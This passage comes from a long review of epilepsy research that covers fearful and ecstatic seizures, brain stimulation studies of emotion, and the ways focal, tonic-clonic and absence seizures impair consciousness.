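| Children under 16 monitored at one Madrid hospital | Fear as the main symptom, confirmed on video and EEG | 0.43% |
| Patients with drug-resistant prefrontal epilepsy | Any emotional feeling or behavior | 79% |

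Much of the variation between studies comes from their definitions. The Madrid team counted only fear that it had recorded in real time, while some of the other studies relied on questionnaires or old medical charts. The prefrontal patients had seizures in a part of the brain that helps control emotion, and researchers counted any emotional feeling or behavior in these patients.

### What ictal fear is like

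Ictal fear is fear caused by the seizure discharge itself, unlike the alarm a person may feel on realizing that a seizure has begun. Ugalde-Canitrot and colleagues searched the records of 1,624 children and found 12 who had described fear, fright or panic. They excluded four who did not have epileptic seizures and a fifth whose fear was inconsistent. The remaining seven had 130 recorded seizures. In all seven, fear was the main symptom, appeared within the first 5 to 10 seconds and took the same form each time, and the child stayed conscious for all or most of the seizure.

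During her seizures, one girl ran from an unknown man who was threatening her. Another saw an unknown man attack and kill her whole family. A boy would see something like a monster in a curtain and then realize that it wasn't one. A third girl heard the ordinary sounds around her merge into a creepy noise. Only one child had no frightening hallucination or illusion. She just felt a sudden fright in her belly, and her seizures lasted 2 to 4 seconds. The children generally remembered the fear at least as vividly as real events in their lives, and usually more vividly.

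They also behaved like frightened children, screaming, calling for their mothers and clinging to relatives. More than half covered their faces with both hands. The seizures lasted between 2 seconds and 3 minutes. Heart rate rose by at least a quarter in every child whose seizures lasted long enough to measure it, but the researchers could not tell whether the discharge caused this directly or the children's hearts raced because they were scared.

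When the terror began, the scalp EEG of most of the children showed either no change or a faint, widespread flattening. Slow rhythms appeared only later. Scalp electrodes are poor at detecting activity deep in the brain, so they may have missed intense firing there. But a child can evidently be terrified and fully aware before any strong rhythm reaches the outer cortex.

The series covers seven children from one hospital, all with seizures that drugs did not control. It shows that a discharge can produce a detailed, conscious and very unpleasant experience, but it cannot establish how common such experiences are. Most of the children had such seizures every day or many times a day, and the fear had begun at an average age of about four.

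#### Panic attacks and the fear of seizures

Ictal fear is easy to mistake for a panic attack. *Ictal Fear or Panic Attack, This Is the Question* (Castellana, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2024) describes a 25-year-old woman whom doctors had treated for panic for 15 years. Since age eight she had suffered sudden fear, palpitations and nausea for about a minute at a time, and an antidepressant had not helped. Video and EEG monitoring recorded five seizures, during which she made chewing movements, asked the staff for help and phoned her parents. In one she saw people in the room who were watching her and telling her to breathe. A brain scan showed a probable malformation in the right amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps process threats.

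Castellana and colleagues list several ways to tell the two conditions apart. Many patients also develop a persistent fear of their next seizure, which is different again:

| | Ictal fear | Panic attack | Fear of having a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | During the seizure, typically for 0.5 to 2 minutes | For 5 to 10 minutes | Between seizures, often daily |
| Alertness | Sometimes reduced | Preserved | Preserved |
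| Other experiences | Sometimes hallucinations or déjà vu | Very rarely hallucinations or déjà vu | Worry about the next seizure |
| Automatic movements, such as chewing | Common | Infrequent | None |
| Avoidance of places or activities | Not typical | Common | Common |

None of these signs is decisive. The League's page lists impaired awareness as one sign of a fearful seizure, but the Madrid children stayed aware, and the woman with the amygdala malformation could answer questions and follow instructions. People with epilepsy also have ordinary panic attacks about six times as often as other people, so the same patient may have both fearful seizures and panic attacks.

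Fear of the next seizure can become so disabling that some patients limit their daily activities to avoid situations in which one might happen, according to *Exploring anticipatory anxiety of seizures in patients with epilepsy*. Castellana and colleagues consider such anxiety uncommon in people with ictal fear, but other evidence suggests otherwise. Of 91 patients with drug-resistant focal epilepsy who had a psychiatric assessment, 41 had this persistent anxiety. They were more likely than the other 50 to show distress during their seizures or tell the examiner about it, regardless of how conscious they were during the seizures. Among the 28 patients with suitable recordings from inside the brain, the amygdala was more often part of the region where seizures began in those with the anxiety than in those without it.

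The effects of fear auras can outlast the seizures. *Association of fear auras with mood and anxiety disorders after temporal lobectomy* compares patients before and after surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe. Mood and anxiety disorders became less common in the control patients but not in those who had had fear auras, who often had these disorders even if their seizures had stopped. One possible explanation is that repeated fear during seizures trains the amygdala the way repeated real threats do.

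### Where the fear comes from

Neurologists have long traced fear during seizures to the inner part of the temporal lobe, especially the amygdala. Electrical stimulation studies in the 1970s and 1980s supported this, since stimulating the amygdala seemed almost always to produce an emotional response, most often fear. Later cases show that seizures that cause fear can also start in many other parts of the brain.

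*Occipital Lobe Epilepsy With Ictal Fear* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a 10-year-old boy who would suddenly look terrified and scream for his mother or a doctor. He remembered the fear but said it had no content. Doctors placed 13 electrodes inside his brain and recorded four seizures. In the one the paper shows in detail, the discharge began in the left occipital cortex, which handles vision, and the fear followed 1 second later. The paper gives two times for when the discharge reached the amygdala, 12 and 17 seconds after the onset. Surgeons then removed abnormal tissue from the back of his brain, and he had no seizures in the following year.

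The timing means that the discharge recorded in the amygdala cannot have started the fear, but the amygdala may still have been involved. The published electrode map covers only the left hemisphere, so activity in the right amygdala may have gone unrecorded. An amygdala could also respond normally to signals from the visual cortex, without seizing. In an earlier occipital case that Wang and colleagues discuss, electrical stimulation of the occipital cortex also produced fear, apparently because the discharge spread to the amygdala.

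Two parietal cases give stronger evidence that fear can occur without a seizure in the amygdala. Castellana and colleagues describe two patients whose main symptom was sudden panic. Electrodes in and on the brain traced it to the parietal lobe, with no spread to the inner temporal lobe. In the Madrid series, two children had seizures that involved the hypothalamus, a small structure that regulates the body's internal state. Two others had electrodes implanted, and their fear coincided with discharges in the insula, a fold of cortex that represents the condition of the body. In one of these two, the amygdala and hippocampus were sometimes involved as well. Stimulating the amygdala alone did not evoke fear.

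Ugalde-Canitrot and colleagues conclude that fear depends on a network spread across the brain, which a seizure can enter at different points. If so, the children would have much the same experience wherever the seizure began, as long as it disturbed this network early. This fits the range of starting points better than a single fear center does. It is also hard to disprove, because electrodes sample only a small part of the brain, and any fear the recordings don't explain can be attributed to a region without electrodes.

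#### Fear in the frontal lobe

The largest set of recordings covers 469 seizures in 42 patients whose seizures began in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Doctors made the recordings before surgery, using electrodes inside the brain (SEEG). Two observers independently scored the patients' faces, movements, voices and general appearance, and they agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). Emotional feelings or behavior occurred in 33 of the 42 patients (79%), and 27 showed visible signs. Fear, defense and aggression were much more common than friendly or cheerful behavior.

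The researchers then compared the scores with the recordings, using one typical seizure from each patient, and found two main patterns of negative behavior. In patients with an "active threat response", the seizures involved the posterior orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), the anterior cingulate cortex and the outer prefrontal cortex. In patients with "passive fear", they involved the posterior orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and other inner temporal structures. Which regions take part may therefore affect whether a patient fights or cowers. These are differences between groups, so they can't reliably predict a single patient's behavior, and the 79% is a share of patients, not of seizures.

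In three other patients, signals from the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex became less correlated as their terror began. *Abnormal binding and disruption in large scale networks involved in human partial seizures* shows recordings from one of them, who began to scream, kick and throw punches at the examiner at that moment. The researchers compared the correlation between pairs of regions with its level in a quiet period before the seizure, and counted a drop only if it exceeded two standard deviations. Some other pairs of regions became more correlated.

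If the orbitofrontal cortex normally helps to regulate the amygdala's response to threats, a loss of contact between the two could leave that response unchecked. But correlation does not show which region lost control of which, or whether the loss preceded the terror or resulted from it, and the finding comes from only three patients. It still matters for interpreting network activity, because two regions can each fire as much as before while the coordination between them fails.

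### What happens when doctors stimulate the amygdala

Recordings show which regions are active during fear, but stimulating a region is a better test of whether it causes the fear. Surgical teams already use stimulation to find the tissue that triggers seizures and to avoid cutting tissue with important functions.

In *Human amygdala stimulation effects on emotion physiology and emotional experience*, Inman, Bijanki and colleagues (2020) stimulated the amygdala in nine patients without telling them when. They raised the voltage in steps from 1 to 12 volts and compared the results with sham stimulation and stimulation of the outer temporal lobe. Only amygdala stimulation changed the body, making the skin conduct electricity better (a sign of sweating) and generally slowing the heart. Both effects grew with the voltage. Breathing mostly stayed the same, and nobody had a seizure.

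Only one of the nine felt afraid. Emory Health Sciences, where the team worked, quotes him as saying "it was like I was about to get attacked by a dog." He was also the only one whose heart sped up. Yet he said "this is fun", explaining that he felt fear in his body but knew he wasn't in danger. When the team stimulated both sides in another patient, the patient smelled "burnt peppermint" and at higher voltages used words such as "weird" and "joy". The researchers caution that patients may have had brief or subtle feelings they didn't mention.

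Amygdala stimulation can affect the brain without the person noticing anything. *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects* reports that patients remembered objects better the next day when they had received stimulation while viewing them. The patients could not tell stimulation from sham stimulation, and none reported an emotion during the 80 stimulation trials in the memory task.

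Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions*, studied a larger group of 48 patients and obtained 250 responses. Half were bodily changes such as nausea, chest discomfort or a pause in breathing, and 18% were emotional. To exclude effects of the epilepsy, the researchers looked separately at responses that were new to the patient and left no abnormal activity on the EEG. These included 25 emotional responses from eight patients, 22 negative and three positive. The negative emotions included fear, anger, disgust and grief, and the positive ones were happiness, tenderness and relaxation.

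In this separate group, the average current was 1.93 milliamps for emotional responses and 1.95 for bodily ones, so whether a patient felt an emotion or just felt sick didn't obviously depend on the strength of the current. However, the current varied a lot between patients. The 18% also overstates how often current in the amygdala makes someone emotional, because the team counted only stimulations that had some effect.

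Emotions are rarer still when doctors stimulate the whole range of sites that surgery requires. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* covers 500 patients and about 10,000 electrode contacts, of which 201 (2%) produced an emotion. After the researchers removed cases in which stimulation set off an aura or abnormal activity that continued afterward, 85 contacts remained:

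| Emotion | Contacts | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 35 | 16 |
| Anxiety | 6 | 3 |
| Happiness | 37 | 9 |
| Depression | 7 | 3 |

As many electrode contacts produced happiness as fear, but almost twice as many patients felt fear, because a few people had many sites that made them happy. Doctors place electrodes based on where they suspect the seizures start, so neither count measures what share of the brain can produce each feeling.

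Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with epilepsy, whose brains may respond unusually. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two people without epilepsy who had electrodes in both amygdalae to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. Stimulation gave them vivid mental scenes with sounds, smells and an emotional tone, and they remained fully aware of where they really were.

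The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett sees this variety as evidence against dedicated emotion centers. In her notes on *Electrical stimulation studies of emotion*, she points out that stimulating the same region has different effects in different people, many of them not emotional, and that stimulating regions not usually associated with emotion can produce it. Some of the variation may have a simpler cause, such as electrodes a few millimeters apart reaching different cells. Either way, exciting the amygdala is not enough to make a person afraid.

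### Fearful behavior without felt fear

Seizures sometimes separate the body's alarm response from the feeling of fear, as the amygdala experiments do. *Ictal Affect*, an older paper on emotion in epilepsy, reports that minor seizures can cause extensive changes in the body without any emotion, and that when a patient does feel an emotion, it sometimes doesn't match the bodily signs.

The League allows for this mismatch in its definition of an emotional seizure, which includes "the appearance of altered emotion without the subjective emotion". The clearest example is the gelastic seizure, in which patients burst out laughing or giggling, usually without feeling happy. Patients with crying seizures may or may not feel sad. In *Behavioural expression of ictal embarrassment* (2026), Scarabello, Pelliccia and colleagues describe a 40-year-old woman who looked embarrassed during her seizures but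 felt intensely positive emotion.

Conversely, patients can feel an emotion during a seizure without showing it. In the prefrontal series, 33 patients had some emotional feeling or behavior but only 27 showed visible signs, so the other six must have felt an emotion that the observers could not see.

In every Madrid child, fearful behavior came with a frightening experience. This doesn't show that the two always go together, because the team selected children whose accounts already included fear, fright or panic. A child who screamed but felt no fear would not have entered the study. The prefrontal results have a related weakness, since many of the scores describe how patients looked rather than what they felt.

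In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposes that circuits through the amygdala control defensive behavior and bodily arousal unconsciously, while the conscious experience of fear comes from cortical circuits involved in cognition. Threatening images shown too briefly for people to notice can activate the amygdala and arouse the body without any reported fear. The same can happen when threats are shown to people with blindsight, who respond to things that brain damage prevents them from consciously seeing.

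If that is right, a discharge confined to the lower circuits could produce a racing heart and a scream without terror. The occipital and parietal cases also fit, because the fear in them began without any recorded discharge in the amygdala. The main objection is that all this evidence relies on reports. Someone who doesn't report fear may have felt some without noticing or remembering it. In *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* (2026), Saouda, Kassem-Scott and colleagues describe a man who spoke coherently about his terror of dying, in the right language for each listener, and afterward remembered nothing.

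Fearful behavior is evidence that a patient feels fear, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else the patient does. Screaming alone is weaker evidence than screaming, asking for help and describing an attacker.

### Seizures that feel good

Some seizures begin with bliss. Picard, a Geneva neurologist who has interviewed many patients who have them, describes a warmth that rises from the feet to the head, or a feeling that velvet covers the body. Time seems to stop, colors and outlines become sharper, and everything seems to make perfect sense. Some patients feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has disappeared. Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, gave such an experience to Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot*.

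After more detailed interviews, Picard came to think that the core of these ecstatic seizures is certainty, an absence of all doubt, and that the bliss follows from it. She had first thought that the core was intense pleasure. Some patients say that the experience changed their lives. One stopped fearing death, and an atheist physicist became a Christian. *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus* notes that some patients are reluctant to take medication because they want to keep having the pleasant sensations.

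Ecstatic seizures seem to be rare. A 2016 review found 52 published cases, and Picard knows of about 30 patients, only some of whom are in the literature. The true number is probably higher, because patients find the experience hard to describe and worry that doctors will think they are mentally ill. People with terrifying seizures have more reason to seek help, so published cases may make seizures look worse on average than they are.

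#### Stimulating the insula

Doctors used to trace ecstatic seizures to the temporal lobe, and many do start there. The first evidence that the pleasure itself comes from the insula was the case of a 23-year-old woman described in *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*. Since age 12, she had felt bliss and a sense of floating at the start of her seizures. Electrodes showed that the discharge began in the inner part of the right temporal lobe and quickly reached the dorsal anterior (upper front) insula. Stimulating that spot gave her a "very pleasant funny sensation of floating" identical to her usual aura. When doctors stimulated her right amygdala, she felt anxious and had pressure in her stomach. Stimulation at her other electrodes had neither effect.

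In this comparison, the brain, the medication and the person giving the report were all the same, whereas these usually differ between a frightened patient and a happy one.

By 2023, stimulation of the dorsal anterior insula had reproduced the aura in at least six people with ecstatic epilepsy, though only three of these cases had been published. Stimulation can also induce ecstatic states in people whose own seizures are not ecstatic. *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, by Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, adds three such cases to the two previously known. But Picard acknowledges that stimulating the same region produces nothing ecstatic in many other patients. The positive cases show only that activity there can cause bliss in some people.

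#### Why losing a signal might feel like certainty

Picard's explanation starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense, including signals from the heart, lungs and gut. The anterior insula is thought to compare each bodily signal $s$ with the prediction $\hat{s}$ and send on the difference, the prediction error:

$$e = s - \hat{s}$$

Normally the error is close to zero only if the prediction was good. But if a discharge stops the insula from making the comparison, the rest of the brain also receives no error and may respond as if the prediction were perfect. The body then feels exactly as it should. Because the insula combines signals from the body with those from the outside world, everything else may seem right too.

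In a second version of the hypothesis, which concerns surprise in general, the anterior insula signals to the rest of the brain when errors of any kind are larger than expected, and the seizure blocks this signal. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* (Picard, Bossaerts and Bartolomei, 2021) combines the two versions and attributes the mental clarity to the suppression of both kinds of signal.

Both versions explain why patients report certainty as well as pleasure. People with anxiety disorders or a low tolerance for uncertainty tend to have more activity in the dorsal anterior insula, which offers some indirect support. But the recordings only show where the discharge goes. They don't show which computation it interrupts, and it might just as well activate a circuit for well-being directly.

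One of the Madrid children is hard to fit into any simple account based on the insula. Her terror coincided with discharges in the right dorsal anterior insula and the adjacent frontal cortex, almost exactly where stimulation has produced ecstasy in others, and stimulating those sites brought on her fear. Her cortex was malformed there, which may have changed its connections. The discharge may also have affected neighboring frontal circuits that were not involved in the ecstatic patients' seizures, or excited cells that an ecstatic seizure silences. No one has compared the two kinds of seizure closely enough to choose between these explanations.

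### What decides the valence

Valence, or how good or bad an experience feels, seems to depend on which circuits a discharge affects and how it changes them. The woman who felt bliss from one electrode and anxiety from another is the most direct evidence that the choice of circuit matters. The three patients whose amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex fell out of sync suggest that the type of change matters too. So does the Madrid girl, whose discharges affected the same small region linked to bliss.

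The side of the brain seems to matter less, since a discharge on the right can feel terrible or wonderful. In a review of 144 people with ictal fear, cited by Wang and colleagues, 68% had seizures that started on the right. Among published ecstatic cases with a known side, 23 were on the right and 18 on the left.

These studies provide no evidence that more excitation feels worse or better, and the total amount of firing is a poor guide to whether a person having a seizure feels fear, pleasure or no emotion. Children were terrified while their scalp EEG barely changed, and Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same current to produce emotions as to produce nausea. Stronger stimulation does arouse the body more, and it may make an existing feeling more intense. But a discharge that keeps spreading tends to end the experience by taking away consciousness.

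The same should apply to a simulated brain that works like a human one. An observer could not infer terror from a high average firing rate alone, or rule it out because the rate was nearly normal. To compare the simulation with patients, the observer would need to know which regions were involved and how their connections were working. Many existing models lack the relevant brain regions. The simulated piece of rat cortex that burst in synchrony has no amygdala, insula or hypothalamus, so patients' reports of fear and bliss give no particular reason to expect either in it.

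## How seizures take away consciousness

A spreading seizure usually ends fear or bliss by making the person unconscious. A discharge that stays in one temporal lobe can also take away consciousness, leaving the person staring blankly and unable to answer a question, even though neurologists don't consider the temporal lobe by itself essential for consciousness.

Seizures seem to take consciousness away in at least three ways. In many focal seizures, activity in the cortex outside the seizure slows down as it does in sleep. In a tonic-clonic seizure, neurons across much of the cortex fire more than usual. In an absence seizure, the cortex and thalamus fall into a strong rhythm, while the average firing rate stays the same or falls. *Consciousness and epilepsy* (Blumenfeld, 2005) proposed that all three affect the association cortex, the parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that combine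 information from other regions. Most of the evidence comes from testing whether patients or animals respond, which is an imperfect sign of consciousness.

### Focal seizures and the sleeping cortex

Recordings from inside the brain during temporal lobe seizures show fast seizure activity in the temporal lobe. If the patient loses consciousness, the frontal and parietal cortex also develops slow waves of 1 to 2 cycles per second, like those of deep sleep, anesthesia and coma. Patients who stay conscious don't show these slow waves.

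According to the network inhibition hypothesis, the seizure causes these slow waves indirectly. It excites inhibitory cells deep in the brain, which suppress the arousal systems, the groups of neurons in the brainstem, thalamus and basal forebrain that keep the cortex awake. The cortex then receives less acetylcholine and other arousing transmitters and falls into a sleep-like state, even if the seizure never spreads to the frontal or parietal lobes.

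Early support came from rats under light anesthesia, so nobody could test whether the seizures changed their behavior. In *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model*, Sieu, Singla and colleagues (2024) used awake mice. They trained the mice to lick a water spout when they heard a sound, then started seizures by briefly stimulating the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe. They recorded 225 seizures in 26 mice. The mice responded to every sound in the baseline period. During seizures, they responded to every sound within a second in 72 cases, missed every sound in 37, and did some of each in 116.

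The mice missed more sounds when the slow waves were stronger. Slow-wave power in the frontal cortex rose about 5.5-fold (7.4 decibels) in seizures in which the mice missed every sound, and about 2.2-fold (3.5 decibels) in seizures in which they responded normally to every sound. Neurons in the frontal cortex alternated between activity and near silence, as they do in deep sleep, and the strength of their combined signal fell by 19%.

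Acetylcholine in the frontal cortex fell during seizures in which the mice missed every sound, but on average it did not fall during seizures in which they responded normally. Before a seizure, a sound that predicted water triggered a pulse of acetylcholine within a quarter of a second, and during seizures these pulses were related to whether the mouse responded to a particular sound. *Decreased cholinergic neuronal firing in a mouse model of temporal lobe seizures* also reports that acetylcholine-releasing neurons fire less during such seizures.

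Liu, Sieu and colleagues (2025), in *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways*, traced how a hippocampal seizure could reduce the supply of acetylcholine:

1. The seizure excites the lateral septum, a relay between the hippocampus and the arousal systems that contains many inhibitory cells.
2. These cells release GABA onto the nucleus basalis, which supplies the cortex with acetylcholine.
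3. They also inhibit the paratenial nucleus, a part of the thalamus that normally excites the nucleus basalis.
4. The nucleus basalis, with more inhibition and less excitation, sends less acetylcholine to the cortex.

Measurements during seizures fit each step of the pathway. The combined signal from neurons rose by 19% in the lateral septum and fell by 8% in the paratenial nucleus. In the nucleus basalis, GABA rose and the excitatory transmitter glutamate fell. But the pathway doesn't fully explain the recovery period. Inhibitory cells in the septum returned to normal within 5 seconds of the seizure's end, but GABA stayed high for about 30 seconds, so some of it must have come from elsewhere.

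Most of these findings are correlations. Earlier rat experiments give better evidence that the septum causes the change, because stimulating it without a seizure produced slow waves and made the animals stop moving. Cutting the fornix, a fiber bundle through which hippocampal seizures reach the septum, prevented the slow waves and the changes in behavior. Much of this work comes from Blumenfeld's laboratory at Yale, which proposed the hypothesis. The mouse studies also excluded seizures that spread to the frontal electrode, so they can't show how often direct spread is the cause.

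Repeated seizures may weaken the arousal systems even between attacks. *Nucleus basalis functional connectivity aberrations in temporal lobe epilepsy* calls this the extended network inhibition hypothesis. Earlier studies found that in people with temporal lobe epilepsy, activity in the thalamus and brainstem arousal systems was less closely coordinated with the rest of the brain. This coordination could recover after successful surgery.

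A seizure could take away a simulated brain's consciousness by suppressing its arousal systems only if the simulation included those systems or something that did the same job. A model of the cortex alone has no basal forebrain or brainstem to suppress. Its activity might still shift to slow waves, but for a different reason.

### Too much synchrony

Global workspace theory suggests another way for a focal seizure to impair consciousness. On this theory, much of the brain's processing is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when the association cortex makes it available to many brain systems at once. This requires some synchrony between distant regions, but if a seizure synchronizes them too strongly, they can no longer exchange information properly.

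If a brain region can send any of eight equally likely patterns, each pattern carries three bits of information, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify it. If a seizure limits the region to two patterns, each carries at most one bit on average. If the region repeats a fixed rhythm, each pattern is predictable from the ones before it, so the region's connections transmit almost no information, even though they still work and may carry many spikes.

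*Impaired consciousness during temporal lobe seizures is related to increased long-distance cortical-subcortical synchronization* (Arthuis, Valton and colleagues, 2009) reported that impaired consciousness was associated with greater synchrony between the cortex and deeper brain structures. Later studies found the same association in seizures from the parietal and frontal lobes. In general, the greater the synchrony between the thalamus and cortex, the deeper the impairment. This doesn't prove that synchrony causes the impairment, because a more severe seizure may increase both.

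The workspace account and the network inhibition hypothesis could both be right, since a seizure might suppress arousal and also lock the thalamus and cortex into a shared rhythm. But they imply different ways to restore consciousness while the seizure continues. Stimulating the arousal systems should help if loss of arousal is the main problem, but if the shared rhythm is the main problem, the treatment would also have to break it up.

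### Loss of signal complexity

If consciousness requires the brain to exchange varied information, brain signals should become less varied when a seizure impairs consciousness. *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* (El Youssef, Jegou et al., 2022) tested this with SEEG recordings of 36 temporal lobe seizures in 16 patients.

Their measure was permutation entropy. Take three successive values of a recorded signal and note only their order, such as lowest, highest, middle. Three different values can have six possible orders. Repeat this along the recording and count how often each order appears. The entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

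$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\,\log p(\pi)$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the share of triplets with order $\pi$. If all six orders are equally common, as in random noise, $H$ is 1. A signal that only rises has one order and an entropy of 0. A slow, smooth wave mostly goes steadily up or steadily down, so two orders dominate and $H$ is about 0.39.

El Youssef and colleagues calculated the entropy over 10-second windows and subtracted its pre-seizure average. They called the drop at the lowest point during the seizure $\Delta E$. Separately, two neurologists scored each patient's consciousness from 0 (unaffected) to 9 (completely lost), using signs such as responses, eye contact, appropriate behavior and later memory.

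In the nine seizures that left consciousness intact (scores of 0 or 1), $\Delta E$ stayed close to zero. Entropy fell much further in the 20 seizures with profound impairment (scores of 6 to 9). A $\Delta E$ cutoff of −0.135 separated these two groups perfectly, but the seven seizures with moderate impairment were on both sides of it.

Entropy fell mainly in the temporal lobes when patients stayed conscious, but across both hemispheres, including the association cortex, when they were profoundly impaired. The time from the start of the seizure to the lowest entropy had no clear relation to the degree of impairment.

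The researchers chose the cutoff using the same seizures that it separated, so the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems. All nine seizures with intact consciousness came from five patients, and only one of those patients also had a seizure with profound impairment. The comparison is therefore mostly between different people, whose electrodes were in different places. Few electrodes covered the parietal lobes, and not every patient had any in the thalamus.

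The entropy result may also partly repeat the slow-wave finding. Slow waves are smooth, so they lower permutation entropy whatever their effect on communication between regions. The measure would be more informative if it predicted impairment better than slow-wave power does, but the study did not compare the two.

### Tonic-clonic seizures

In *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness in focal impaired awareness versus tonic-clonic*, Juan, Górska and colleagues (2023) asked whether the cortex also falls into a sleep-like state during tonic-clonic seizures. They compared 129 focal seizures that impaired consciousness with 50 focal-to-bilateral tonic-clonic seizures, recorded in 41 patients using a total of 3,386 electrodes in or on the brain.

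The researchers measured slow-wave power, at 1 to 4 cycles per second, and the beta/delta ratio, which divides power at 15 to 25 cycles per second by slow-wave power and tends to fall in sleep. They also measured high-gamma activity, at 80 to 150 cycles per second. When this activity rises and falls in step with slower rhythms, it indicates that the tissue has joined the seizure. Finally, they counted the recording sites where fast activity had become strong enough, relative to slow activity, to suggest that the tissue there had joined too.

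| | Focal seizure with impaired consciousness | Focal-to-bilateral tonic-clonic seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | Little change in the first half, then a rise in all areas | A fall in some areas before the seizure generalizes, then a rise in all areas |
| Beta/delta ratio | Falls outside the region where the seizure began | Rises throughout the cortex |
| High-gamma activity | Small or mixed changes | More than doubles in all areas, then more than triples |
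| Recording sites that joined the seizure | 45% | 69% |
| Patients unable to interact with the examiner | 50% in the second half | All, once the seizure had generalized |

The tonic-clonic seizures produced slow waves, and in the second half these were stronger in the parietal and occipital cortex than during the focal seizures. But fast activity increased even more. A sleeping brain would not show this combination, so Juan and colleagues describe the change as a paradoxical activation of the cortex.

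High-gamma activity can be misleading because muscles produce similar frequencies, and people convulse violently in these seizures. To check for this, the researchers compared the brain signals with muscle recordings from five seizures. Muscle activity accounted for only about 1.3% of the variation in the brain signals.

Recordings from individual neurons also suggest that the increase was real. In three seizures from two more patients, tiny electrodes recorded neurons more than 2 centimeters from where the seizure began. Before the seizure generalized, the average firing rate rose by 52% in one seizure and fell by 43% and 48% in the other two. After it generalized, the rate was above its original level in all three, by 83%, 216% and 235%. Two or three times the normal rate is a large change for the cortex but far below the hundreds of spikes per second in a saturated simulation.

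Patients were already severely impaired before they began to convulse. On video, 93% failed to follow instructions to move during this phase, compared with 54% in the first half of the focal seizures. Before the convulsions, slow waves had decreased in some areas, while high-gamma activity had increased in the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex. Sleep-like slow waves are therefore unlikely to explain the early impairment.

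The study can't show that the extra firing caused unconsciousness. Only nine patients had both types of seizure, so most comparisons are between people, and the firing rates come from three seizures. High-gamma activity was especially synchronized in the amygdala and hippocampus. Juan and colleagues suggest that an arousal center deeper in the brain might drive the increase across the cortex, but they had no direct recordings from one.

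They also question whether excessive synchrony explains unconsciousness in tonic-clonic seizures, because the seizure activity began at more widely scattered times across recording sites than it did in focal seizures. But their test looked for timing differences of more than a second. Two regions could join a seizure several seconds apart and then fire in close synchrony, so the scattered timing is weak evidence against the workspace account.

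Brain scans suggest that the extra activity is strongest in association cortex. Blumenfeld describes blood-flow scans of patients given seizures by electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression. Blood flow rose most in the frontal and parietal association cortex, while many other regions were less affected, even though the patients' whole bodies convulsed. Doctors give this therapy under anesthesia, so the scans show where activity rises but not what made the patients unconscious.

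### Absence seizures

Researchers long disagreed about whether cortical activity rises or falls in absence seizures. Human scans mostly showed a decrease, while scans of anesthetized animals often showed an increase. McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, avoided anesthesia by slowly training rats with inherited absence epilepsy to tolerate a scanner. During seizures, the scanner signal, which depends on blood oxygen, fell in the awake rats' cortex and rose in their thalamus, as it does in people.

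They also tested whether the rats responded to tones that signaled a sugary drink. The rats responded to 88% of the tones between seizures, 0.4% during seizures, and 78% after seizures. However, a tone can interrupt a rat's absence seizure, and the researchers counted only seizures that continued after the tone. This may have excluded seizures that ended because the rat heard the tone, making the loss of responsiveness look more complete than it was.

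In a second test, rats licked a spout that delivered drinks at unpredictable times. They kept licking to some extent during 158 of 3,146 seizures, or about 5%. These seizures were shorter than the others, averaging 5.9 seconds compared with 8.9, and had weaker rhythms on the EEG.

#### Less firing, but not in every neuron

Average firing in the rats' somatosensory cortex fell from 4.5 to 3.5 spikes per second during seizures, and in the connected part of the thalamus it fell from 13.2 to 9.1. The spikes also became more rhythmic. McCafferty and colleagues write the overall change in firing rate as

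$$\Delta S = (PS - TD)\,F$$

Here $PS$ is the number of extra spikes per neuron during the sharp spike of each EEG cycle, $TD$ is the number lost during the slow wave, and $F$ is the number of cycles per second. At about 7 cycles per second, the drop in the cortex amounts to one spike per neuron every seven cycles. Responses can therefore disappear almost completely even when neurons lose only slightly more spikes than they gain.

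The average conceals four patterns:

| Firing during the seizure | Cortical neurons | Thalamic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Lower throughout | 37% | 47% |
| Brief peak at the start, then back to normal | 28% | 17% |
| No clear change | 26% | 32% |
| Higher throughout | 9% | 4% |

All four groups became more rhythmic, including the neurons whose average firing rate did not change. This suggests that the timing of spikes matters at least as much as their number. Sere and colleagues' recordings, in which the average rate hardly changed, support the same conclusion.

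Meyer, Maheshwari and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous suppression of visual cortex during absence seizures in stargazer mice*, found that about 80% of neurons in the visual cortex became less active. The same neuron could behave differently from one seizure to the next, whereas the patterns in the rats were largely consistent. The neurons also showed surprisingly little synchrony. But the researchers measured calcium inside the cells, which changes more slowly than the voltage, so they may have missed synchrony within each cycle of the rhythm.

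Neurons in the thalamus fire less during these seizures even though the cortex excites them strongly. *Clinical and experimental insight into pathophysiology, comorbidity and therapy of absence seizures* proposes, as the most likely explanation, that the cortex excites a nearby layer of inhibitory neurons even more strongly, and these suppress the thalamic cells that send signals back to the cortex. The scanner signal in the rats' thalamus rose despite the reduced firing, so a brighter area on a scan doesn't necessarily mean that neurons there are firing more.

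#### Why some absence seizures spare responses

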